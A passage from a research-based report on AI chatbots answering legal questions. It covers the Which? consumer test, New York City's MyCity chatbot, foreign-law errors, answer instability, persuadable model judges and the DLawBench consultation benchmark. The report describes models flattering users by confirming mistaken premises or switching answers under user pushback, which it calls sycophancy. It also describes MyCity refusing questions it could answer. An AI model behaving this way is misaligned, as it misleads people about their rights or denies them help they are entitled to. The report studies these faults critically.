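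Drozdov and colleagues do not report how lawyers would score on Legal Research Bench. The 15 lawyers who wrote and reviewed its questions had an average of 15 years' experience and spent about four hours on each question. Lawyers in the 2025 study spent 23 minutes answering each question. They often lost marks for leaving something out, and under the new rules one such omission would have meant no marks for that question.

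## Everyday questions: the Which? test and New York City's business chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about the law have more ordinary questions than those in Legal Research Bench, such as how to get out of a slow broadband contract or whether a shop has to accept cash. Two investigations, one in Britain and one in New York, put such questions to chatbots the public was already using, and both found answers that could cost people money. The evidence is less systematic than a benchmark's because neither investigation published an error rate for legal questions.

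### Forty questions for six AI tools

Which? is a British consumer organisation that tests products and runs legal and money helplines. In September 2025 it asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, Perplexity scored 71 out of 100, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) 70, Gemini 69, Microsoft's Copilot 68, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55.

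The researchers used a clean browser and a UK internet address for every question. Experts, including helpline staff, then marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to consult a professional. A correct answer could lose marks for lacking this warning, so a score of 71 does not mean that 71% of the answers were right.

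The order of the top four tools means little, because no tool answered any question more than once and a second run could easily have reordered tools that were a point apart. The experts reviewed 228 answers, 40 from each of five tools and 28 from AI Overviews, because Google showed no overview for the other 12 questions. Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score for the missing answers, but the adjusted score is comparable with the others only if those 12 questions were about as hard as the rest.

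The press release gives no separate scores for legal questions. In *Can you trust AI?*, the organisation's article on the test, Laughlin reports that AI Overviews did better than Gemini on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights.

Each group of questions included one with garbled wording or a deliberate mistake. One asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", but the annual limit for ISAs, which are tax-free savings or investment accounts, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and even Meta AI, which came last overall, corrected it.

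### Slow broadband and a bad builder

When asked about broadband that is slower than promised, AI Overviews and Meta AI said that customers could leave any contract without penalty. That right comes from a voluntary code of practice, which binds only its signatories. *Updating and clarifying customers’ right to exit contracts for broadband services* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the right applies when the download speed falls below the provider's guaranteed minimum. The provider then has 30 calendar days to improve the speed before it must let the customer leave, according to another Ofcom notice. The signatories in April 2025 included BT, EE, Sky and TalkTalk, according to the website thinkbroadband.

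For customers of those companies, the chatbots' answer is roughly right, although it omits the 30 days. Customers of other providers have to rely on their contract and on general consumer law. If they cancel because a chatbot told them they could, they may have to pay an early termination charge.

ChatGPT made a similar mistake about travel insurance, which it said was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries. According to Which?, the law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need. In both cases the chatbot stated a real rule but left out the condition that determines who it applies to.

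Gemini's suggestion to withhold money from a builder who does a bad job is harder to call wrong. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a builder must work with reasonable care and skill. If the work falls short, the customer can usually require the builder to redo it, and can claim a price reduction if that is impossible or the builder doesn't do it within a reasonable time. A customer who holds back a fair sum at that stage may be within their rights, but one who stops paying at the first sign of a fault may be in breach of contract and end up with a weaker legal case. Laughlin advises against withholding money because of the risk of breach and because it can leave the dispute in deadlock. Gemini also failed to suggest getting legal advice before going to the small claims court.

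Other errors favoured companies. When asked about compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight, all the tools suggested that it was due only if the airline was at fault. But an airline that blames "extraordinary circumstances" has to prove them, and it may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Passengers who believed the chatbots might drop valid claims. The Which? experts found these answers too favourable to airlines, but the broadband answers were too generous to customers, so the published examples don't consistently favour either side.

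The companies' replies mostly left users to check the answers. Google said that Gemini prompts users to double-check its answers and recommends professionals for legal matters, but in the test it suggested the small claims court without first doing so. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's linked citations, but one of Copilot's travel answers cited Which? without following its advice. OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's search tool and said that its latest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate. GPT-5 had come out the month before the test, so it may have produced some of the answers that Which? criticised. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity sent only an automatic acknowledgement. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the scores are a poor guide to how the same tools would perform now.

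In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, 12% said they always or often relied on AI for legal advice.

### What MyCity told business owners

People may find it harder to doubt a chatbot on a government website. New York City launched one in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its online portal for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, so it combined a general model with retrieval. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, an investigation by The Markup first published on 29 March 2024, found that the chatbot was telling business owners they could do things the law forbids.

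The table compares three of the New York City chatbot's answers with the city law they contradict. Quartz gives the exact wording of the first answer. The rules come from the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination* (2023), the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 34* (2020), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Fast Food Workers* and a City of New York guide for retail employers.

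| The chatbot's answer | What city law requires |
|---|---|
| "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." | Most landlords must accept housing vouchers. The only exceptions are for some rooms in the landlord's or a relative's home and some unadvertised units in buildings for one or two families where the landlord or a relative lives. |
| "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free." | Food stores and shops must accept cash, except for notes above $20 and remote sales, unless they have a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card without a fee. |
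| There are no regulations on telling staff about schedule changes. | Fast food employers must give workers their schedules 14 days in advance and pay extra for changes. Shops with 20 or more workers must give 72 hours' notice. |

These answers would hurt tenants with vouchers, customers without bank accounts and workers who need to plan their week. They would also hurt owners who followed them. A landlord who wilfully refuses a voucher can face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, and a restaurant that refuses cash can be fined up to $1,000 for a first violation.

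The cash rule covers restaurants because the local law defines "food store" to include any business that sells food to be eaten on the premises. A state law has also required retailers to accept cash since 21 March 2026, according to Advertising Law Updates' *New York Law Requiring Retailers to Accept Cash Goes Into Effect*, so the chatbot's answer would now be wrong across New York State.

The scheduling answer is less clearly wrong, because the two notice rules in the table don't cover a small bookshop or an accountant's office. A better response would have been to ask what kind of business the owner ran.

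### Why the errors favoured owners

In all three answers, the chatbot told owners they were free to act. The cause could be party bias towards owners, sycophancy towards the business users it was built for, or ignorance of the law.

The pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because The Markup's published examples mostly concern duties that the law places on owners, and any wrong answer about such a duty favours the owner. A test for bias would also need questions where the law leaves owners free to act, such as whether an accountant's office must publish schedules two weeks ahead. If the chatbot sometimes invented duties in its answers to those questions, that would suggest general inaccuracy rather than bias, since a chatbot biased towards owners would answer them correctly.

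Missing information about local law would also produce errors that favour owners, because businesses can generally do what no law forbids and many of New York's protections go beyond the rules in most of the United States. Federal law does not generally require private landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash, so the first two answers in the table would have been right in many other American cities. The chatbot's retrieval may not have supplied the local rules. According to its web page, it used information from the Department of Small Business Services, but other city agencies enforce the rules on vouchers, cash and schedules. Old training data is a less likely explanation for the voucher answer, because the rule has applied to buildings with six or more units since 2008, as The Habitat Group notes.

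Some errors went beyond local law. Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, which federal law also forbids.

When asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, the chatbot wrongly said yes, and its reasoning was also poor. Boing Boing (2024) printed the full answer, which starts from a real rule that employees who get $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, then concludes that the employer may "therefore" keep a portion. The page it cited is about reporting tips and does not address whether employers can take them. State law forbids an employer to "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities", in the words of the New York State Senate's *Section 196-D Gratuities*. Westlaw made the same kind of mistake about Alaska in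 the unemployment insurance test.

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy didn't cause the error. The question "Are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?" doesn't reveal whether a landlord or a tenant is asking, but the chatbot still wrongly said no. It had once given a Markup reporter the correct answer, but it said no to all ten staff members who asked the question separately. Sycophancy is still possible, because the model may have treated anyone using a business website as an owner.

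One answer looks more like bias towards one party, but it is little evidence of it. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot replied with a firm no, which favours landlords. But when reporters asked the same question twice in the same words, they got two very different answers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

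The simplest explanation for the errors is missing knowledge combined with bad reasoning. This is unproven, because nobody published a paired test of MyCity like those used to measure sycophancy and party bias in other models.

### From disclaimers to shutdown

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted its answers were "wrong in some areas" but said finding problems in public was a normal part of developing new technology. Within days of the first report, the chatbot's page carried a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes.

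In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which covers the agency that ran the chatbot, found that by then it sometimes refused questions it should have answered. This is a less dangerous fault than wrongly telling people they may break the law. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Such sensitivity to wording is a particular problem for people who are not fluent in English.

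The agency told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of its responses received negative feedback. The auditors replied that its accuracy for August 2025 would fall to between 84.8% and 92.7% if the agency divided by the number of questions asked. They also reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The two feedback percentages differ because they have different denominators. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively, which is 71% of the ratings but about 2.3% of the questions. Neither percentage is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who receive a convincing wrong answer may not notice.

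Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, announced in January 2026 that the city would close the chatbot to save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February. The harmful answers date from 2024, and a current model with web search might well find the cash rule. No one knows how often the chatbot was wrong about the law, or whether any owner acted on its advice.

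### Answers from the wrong country

MyCity's answers on vouchers and cash may have described general American law rather than the law that applies in New York City. British and Australian lawyers have found a more obvious version of this problem, in which chatbots apply another country's law.

*We asked ChatGPT for legal advice* reports an early study, from 2024, by Ryan and Hardie, who run a free online law clinic at the Open University in Britain. They put six typical clinic questions about family, employment, consumer and housing law to ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard. The first answers were often based on American law, usually without making this clear. For most questions, the chatbots applied English law only after the researchers asked whether any of it covered the problem. A user who did not know that the first answer was based on American law would have had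 no reason to ask. Some answers also described the divorce law that England and Wales had replaced in April 2022.

These chatbots are long out of date. None of the errors that Which? published in 2025 involved American law, perhaps because the tools could use the UK internet address to identify the country or could search British websites. But Laughlin found that the tools commonly failed to recognise that rules differ within the UK, particularly on legal questions. The law on renting in Wales, for example, differs from the law in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

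Naming the country doesn't always solve the problem. The law firm Allens (2025) tested six models on 30 questions about Australian law in April 2025, running GPT-4o both with and without web search. Allens prompted each model to act as an experienced Australian lawyer and apply Australian law. Each model answered every question three times, and 23 senior lawyers gave up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity.

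One question was how a court would decide whether an organism fell within a patent. Allens reports that nearly all the answers mentioned the "doctrine of equivalents". In countries such as the US, this doctrine can extend a patent to products that do the same thing in a slightly different way, but it is not part of Australian law. Some answers cited invented Australian cases to support it. One GPT-4o answer correctly stated that the doctrine was not Australian law, but then claimed without a source that a Canadian case about it had influenced Australian courts.

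Web search did not reliably help. For a contract question set in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mainly on a Canadian legal guide written by volunteers, plus an English case from 1962. Models probably use foreign law because larger countries have much more legal text in the training data and on the web. The mistake is hard to spot when the foreign law resembles the local law, because most of the answer may be correct.

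The best models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, averaged above eight out of ten on only six of the 30 questions. Models omitted or invented the underlying case or statute in 23% of all answers. The lawyers noticed that the models tended to confirm assumptions in the user's question, as ChatGPT did with the £25,000 ISA allowance.

Allens did not test human lawyers for comparison, and all the models it tested are now old. Most of the AI products in Vals's 2025 study noticed that one question named the wrong jurisdiction, but that question concerned American law, where models have the most text to learn from.

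### What clients bring to law clinics

In April 2026, two students at the University of Sussex described law clinic cases in which people had taken a chatbot's advice. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a tenant who came to the housing clinic with nine legal claims against a landlord, including late protection of the deposit, missing safety certificates and noise. Bouzekrai concluded from the tenant's presentation of the case that AI had helped to prepare it. The problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete or slightly wrong, and only the deposit claim was feasible.

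The other client, described in *AI as a Legal Advisor* (Evans, 2026), already knew their rights in an unusual area of family law and wanted the clinic's opinion on their chances in court, but had not considered mediation. The clinic's supervising solicitor said most solicitors advise clients to settle if they can and treat court as a last resort.

Both clients needed advice about what to do with their rights, and so did the customer whom Gemini told to withhold money from a builder. A chatbot can state the law correctly and still recommend a poor course of action, which most of the benchmarks described so far would not detect.

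Two cases are too few to show how common such advice is. Neither student quotes the chatbot conversations, and the clients may have misunderstood what they were told or reported only part of it. Clinics are also unlikely to hear from people whose chatbot solved the problem. Evans reports that the clinic now receives far fewer enquiries and that more of them are complex. People may be taking simple questions to chatbots instead, but the clinic has not tested that explanation.

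## Which party should win: repeated runs and stronger arguments

The Sussex client who asked about their chances in court wanted a prediction, and some disputes are so close that judges disagree about them. In early 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used 500 such disputes to measure how often a model gives conflicting answers to the same question. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used similar disputes to test how much the result depends on who argues each side.

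### The same dispute, twenty times

US federal appeals usually go to a panel of three judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose decisions in which one of the three dissented. They left out very long decisions. They also left out very short ones, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and cases under state law, because the states' laws differ. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, without hinting at who had won. The model also changed the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the training data of the models being tested.

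The researchers put each question 20 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the temperature set to 0. A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible continuation at each step. The temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable one. At 0 it should always pick the most probable, so the same question should always get the same answer.

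The models often named different winners when asked the same question repeatedly. The researchers defined a model's stability on a question as the share of runs that gave its most common answer, and called the model unstable if that share was below 100%.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
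| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) | not reported |

OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so some variation was to be expected, but o1 was still probably more stable than GPT-4o.

The percentages of unstable questions are higher than the chance that a second attempt will give a different answer, because one stray answer in 20 was enough to make a question count as unstable. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were only just below 100% stability, and at 95% stability, two runs disagree less than 10% of the time. But 20 runs also miss some unstable questions. A model with a true stability of 95% on a question would still give 20 identical answers 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

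Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why answers vary at temperature 0. One likely cause is rounding, because computers get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. Another is that the companies spread requests over servers with different hardware. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Most people who use a chatbot's ordinary app can't set the temperature, so their answers probably vary more than those in the experiment.

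### Instability and error

Conflicting answers can each rest on sound legal analysis. A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had named different winners for the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the competing arguments.

In one case, two law partners and the director of a recovery programme wanted the records of people facing traffic and alcohol charges so that they could send those people advertising. A new Colorado law denied the records to anyone who planned to use them that way. Under free speech law, such a restriction must go no further than necessary to serve the state's interest. Answers that treated the restriction as meeting this standard favoured Colorado, and the others favoured the advertisers. Stability was 55% for Claude, 60% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini, whose answers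 split evenly between the two sides. Someone who asked once would have received a sound argument for one side and no sign that the next run might support the other.

A model's stability is a poor guide to how close a case is. Judges had split on all 500 questions, yet Claude gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 447 of them. The three models were also mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24, though that is more than the roughly 11 expected if their instability had been unrelated.

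Low agreement with the courts does not necessarily show poor legal reasoning, because the dissenting judges in these cases would have scored zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme concluded that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that margin assumes that all 10,000 answers from each model are independent, and most of the 20 answers to any one question were the same. If the sample is the 500 questions, the margin is about four points, and none of the three results is clearly different from chance.

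GPT-4o and Claude picked the same winner 79% of the time, but each matched the court only about 53% of the time. Two models with that accuracy would agree about half the time if their answers were unrelated. The summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, or similar training may have given the models similar biases. Either way, a second chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that the first predicted the court's decision correctly.

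A model can be consistently wrong on questions that do have a right answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put 30 contract questions to a small open model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 12 times each, with some changes to the form of the request. The model gave the same answer all 12 times to 20 of the questions, and four of those 20 answers were wrong.

### Newer measurements

The successors to the models in the 2025 experiment still give conflicting answers. Suttle and Lillis gave newer models the facts and the central legal question from 15 split decisions, without any arguments. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. At those averages, two runs on the same case would disagree at most 6% of the time for Claude and 15% for Gemini. We can't compare these results with the 2025 results to measure how much the models have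 improved, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted the questions with any conflict instead of averaging stability.

Answers vary more on more complicated tasks. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in which each task ran 1,000 times. The table gives the range of the four models' consistency.

| Kind of task | Simpler version | More complex version |
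|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying legal principles to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | below 26% |

Two answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so 17% does not mean that the conclusion changed in the other 83% of cases. The percentages may also rest on very few questions, because at 1,000 runs per task, the 12,000 tests in the article's title would cover only three tasks for each of the four models. The article's recommendation to split a long question into shorter ones fits the large difference between the two columns, at least for analysis and research.

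A model can also identify different legal issues in the same case when it is run again. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the issues from 50 court judgments twice with the same settings, including a temperature of 0. It found 78 issues the first time and 83 the second, but only 63 appeared in both lists.

Even the latest models rarely give identically worded responses to the same request. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent identical requests to seven OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, each through two commercial services. In a test with 49 shorter prompts, nine of the 14 model-service combinations gave varying responses to at least 48 of them. This is weaker evidence about law, because two differently worded answers can reach the same conclusion.

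Claude models have been the most stable in several of these comparisons, including the 2025 experiment and the National Law Review test. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark the same Thai bar exam essays repeatedly. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable, giving almost exactly the same marks each time, while GPT-5.4 Pro's marks varied somewhat. However, Claude 3.5 agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o, despite being much more stable.

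Rewording a question can also change a chatbot's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, a common issue in reading statutes. Each model received nine versions of every question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs, the model gave both possible answers at least once. A pair counted even if only one of the nine answers differed, and some versions used negatives, which the models may have misread.

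### Where models are steadier than judges

When clear rules settle the outcome, models can be more consistent than people. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner reported an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by three models, laypeople and legal professionals, and found far less variation among the models' decisions. Part of that difference is expected because the human decisions came from many different people.

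These results are compatible with the instability in split appeals if most of the variation arises where the law leaves room for judgment. But the consistency makes chatbots less useful for predicting what a real court will do. Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored considerations of justice, whereas people weighed both. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions in a simulated war crimes appeal, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Human judges in the same experiment had responded to sympathy. A chatbot may therefore underestimate the chances of a sympathetic client with a weak legal case. Asking models to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own reduced this rigidity only somewhat.

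Posner said of truly close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Judges are not allowed to flip an actual coin, though. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody matter by coin toss.

### Model advocates before model judges

Suttle and Lillis took five disputes from the 2025 dataset and added five split decisions from each of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

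A model acting as judge then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. The researchers randomly assigned the advocates to the parties. They tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning, in 24,000 trials.

Because each advocate was equally likely to get either side, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should let each advocate win about half the time. The researchers defined persuadability as the distance from that half:

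persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, out of n trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 0.25. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials on average across all pairs, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63% to just over 90%.

The lower averages are less striking than they look, because the formula treats whichever advocate won more often as the stronger, so chance alone pushes the result above 50%. With about 100 trials per pair, the "stronger" advocate would win about 54% of the time even if the judge chose at random. Suttle and Lillis still found a statistically significant effect for all 20 judges.

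The table shows five of them. The last column comes from a follow-up in which the researchers changed only the order of the two sides.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Usual answer when given no arguments | Winner changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 97% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 93% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 92% | 11% |
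| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 72% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, which would explain why it seems the hardest to persuade. Swapping the order changed the winner 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The large commercial models more often favoured the same party whoever argued the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases. That party had won the real case in only six of the 13, which fits the 2025 finding that models predict split decisions little better than chance.

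Suttle and Lillis argue that swapping the order of the arguments changes results more often than instability alone would. This seems right for Claude, because swapping the order changed 18% of results, while two identical runs would disagree at most 6% of the time. For Gemini, instability alone could explain the 11% of results that changed. These comparisons assume that the models are as stable with arguments as without them.

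### When persuasion is a fault

A hearing is pointless if the judge can't be persuaded, and a good advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. But the judge should also decide independently. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, a party with the weakest advocate would raise its average chance of winning from 27% to 73% by swapping advocates with an opponent who had the strongest, on the same facts and law. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) warns that this favors people who can afford the best advocates, human or AI.

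Whether that advantage is unfair depends partly on why the stronger advocate wins. If it finds better legal points, its success may improve the decision, but if it only writes more fluently, the other party loses for no good reason. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had each of two models argue against itself, giving only one copy the legal arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins from 51–49 to 68–32. Legal substance seems to matter, but the effect was mostly small.

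The judges also tended to favour arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law over those that relied on its purpose. The type of argument may not have decided the result, because advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. If it did, the preference for text would be reassuring in a statutory dispute.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate overall. The model judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the model judges may have responded to qualities that people don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a reliable standard. Nobody has run the same experiment on human judges, who may be just as easily swayed by a good advocate.

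### Only one side's argument

People who ask a chatbot about a dispute often give it only their own side. Suttle and Lillis tested a version of this by asking models to decide each case without arguments, then asking again with an argument from GPT-5.1 for the party the model had ruled against. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer 7% of the time, which instability alone could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time and GPT-5.1 17%. Some open models were far easier to sway. DeepSeek 3.1 without reasoning switched 76% of the time and Qwen3-32B with reasoning 93%, so their support for a client's argument is very little evidence of its strength.

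How an argument is presented can matter as much as its content. When Suttle and Lillis included the model's first answer in the conversation and presented the argument as the user's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 55% of the time, which they attribute to sycophancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched 10% of the time and GPT-5.1 11%. With Claude, a user who wants an independent view of an argument would do better to start a new conversation than to object to an earlier answer.

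Even in the one-sided test, the facts came from a neutral summary of a court's decision. A client's account may omit or slant facts that favour the opponent, and a model that resists a one-sided argument still can't correct for facts it never receives. Supplying both sides' arguments helps, but the arguments need to be of similar quality. If a tenant pastes in a letter from the landlord's solicitor beside their own rough notes, the model may favour the letter, and the tenant may give up a claim that a better-written argument would have won.

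## Taking the client's side: simulated consultations and pressure from users

A chatbot advising a tenant or an employee has to get the facts from the client, who may have a mistaken theory of why the law is on their side. *DLawBench*, which researchers at Alibaba, the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere released in June 2026, tests how models handle this by having them interview simulated clients and then write a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Some models wrote well-organised memos that relied on whatever the client believed.

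### What the client believes and what the court found

The researchers started from 461 published court decisions, 264 of them Chinese and 197 from US federal courts. For each, they picked as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected, usually the one who had sued or appealed. Legal experts then wrote every important fact twice, once as the client believes it, in everyday first-person language, and once as the court found it. About two-thirds of the 5,532 pairs conflict, because the court corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's account. The experts had to write each mistake so that a lawyer could find it by asking about the right documents, dates or amounts.

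The model playing the lawyer is given only the client's opening statement and whether Chinese or US law applies, and it can send the client up to ten messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client, is given only the client's version, and shares facts only when the lawyer raises the topic. A panel of three model judges then compares the conversation and the memo with the court's version and with the experts' lists of questions to ask and legal points to address. No judge evaluates a model from its own company.

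Each case runs four times, with the client behaving differently:

- **Cooperative** clients are calm and organised, and answer clearly.
- **Dependent** clients are anxious, know nothing about law, wander off the point and want the lawyer to tell them what to do.
- **Withdrawn** clients distrust the lawyer, give minimal answers and dodge sensitive questions.
- **Adversarial** clients want to win and push back when the lawyer questions their account.

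The table gives the scores of six of the 26 models, averaged over Chinese and US law.

| Model | Facts covered | Questions asked | Facts resolved | Issues resolved | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.376 | 0.489 | 0.358 | 0.424 |
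| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.530 | 0.177 | 0.224 | 0.062 | 0.143 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.076 |

A fact counts as covered if the memo discusses it at all, even if the memo repeats the client's mistake. It counts as resolved only if the memo's treatment matches the court's version. "Issues resolved" is the share of the experts' legal points that the memo addresses. The legal reasoning score is the average of the last two measures, so a score of 0.562 doesn't mean that 56% of clients would have received good advice.

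Dividing facts resolved by facts covered shows roughly how often a model treated a fact correctly once it had mentioned it. The rate was 70% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5 was no better than the other two at correcting what clients told it. It led because it covered more facts, asked more of the right questions and addressed more of the legal points.

About 93% of the claims in GPT-5.5's memos had support in the conversation or the case materials, so checking a memo for made-up facts would miss most of its problems. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for law, came last on every measure.

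Results also varied by subject. GPT-5.5 scored 0.612 on Chinese law and 0.512 on US law. Its US scores ranged from 0.720 for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) to 0.231 for privacy.

### A settlement signed on leaving hospital

One of the paper's examples concerns Huang, a Chinese factory worker who was injured at work on 17 July 2009. On 3 August the factory applied to have the injury officially recognised as a work injury. The next day, as Huang left hospital, the two sides signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan. The factory paid 6,927.92 yuan in total, including the medical and other costs it had already covered. An assessment the following February found a permanent disability, for which the law provided far more compensation.

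Huang believed that the settlement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure, and that the factory now had to pay the difference. The first court held that Huang had signed voluntarily. The appeal court also rejected the argument that the settlement was invalid, but revoked it as grossly unfair. Huang had signed before anyone had assessed the disability, without knowing that the factory had applied for recognition the day before, and for much less than the statutory benefits. After the revocation, Huang still had to claim those benefits separately, minus what the factory had already paid.

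A lawyer could find the stronger argument by asking who had applied for recognition of the injury, and when. Olmo 3 32B Think, an open model, missed the order of events on 3 and 4 August when it interviewed the dependent version of Huang. Its memo adopted the invalidity theory and treated the factory's supposed failure to report the injury as a key issue, although the factory had applied for recognition. The memo also gave the settlement as 40,000 yuan and addressed none of the legal points on the experts' list.

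Agreement would have hurt Huang, who had a good claim on a different ground. The experts' list also includes asking whether the one-year period for seeking revocation has run out, because a worker who spends that year arguing invalidity could lose the better claim. The example is extreme, though, because Olmo ranked 24th of the 26 models and its tenfold error about the settlement was ordinary incompetence rather than a result of siding with the client.

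### Good questions, wrong theory

Claude Opus 4.6 made a subtler mistake in a dispute over performance pay. The client claimed a larger bonus, saying the employer had treated them as an accountant when they were still a deputy finance manager. The model asked three-quarters of the questions on the experts' list, covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it resolved only 10% of the facts and none of the legal issues.

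The model treated the job title as determining the bonus, and a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged a debt. It should first have checked whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus, because without one the claim would probably fail. Instead, it produced a memo with a careful plan for pursuing a weak claim, covering time limits and how to preserve evidence.

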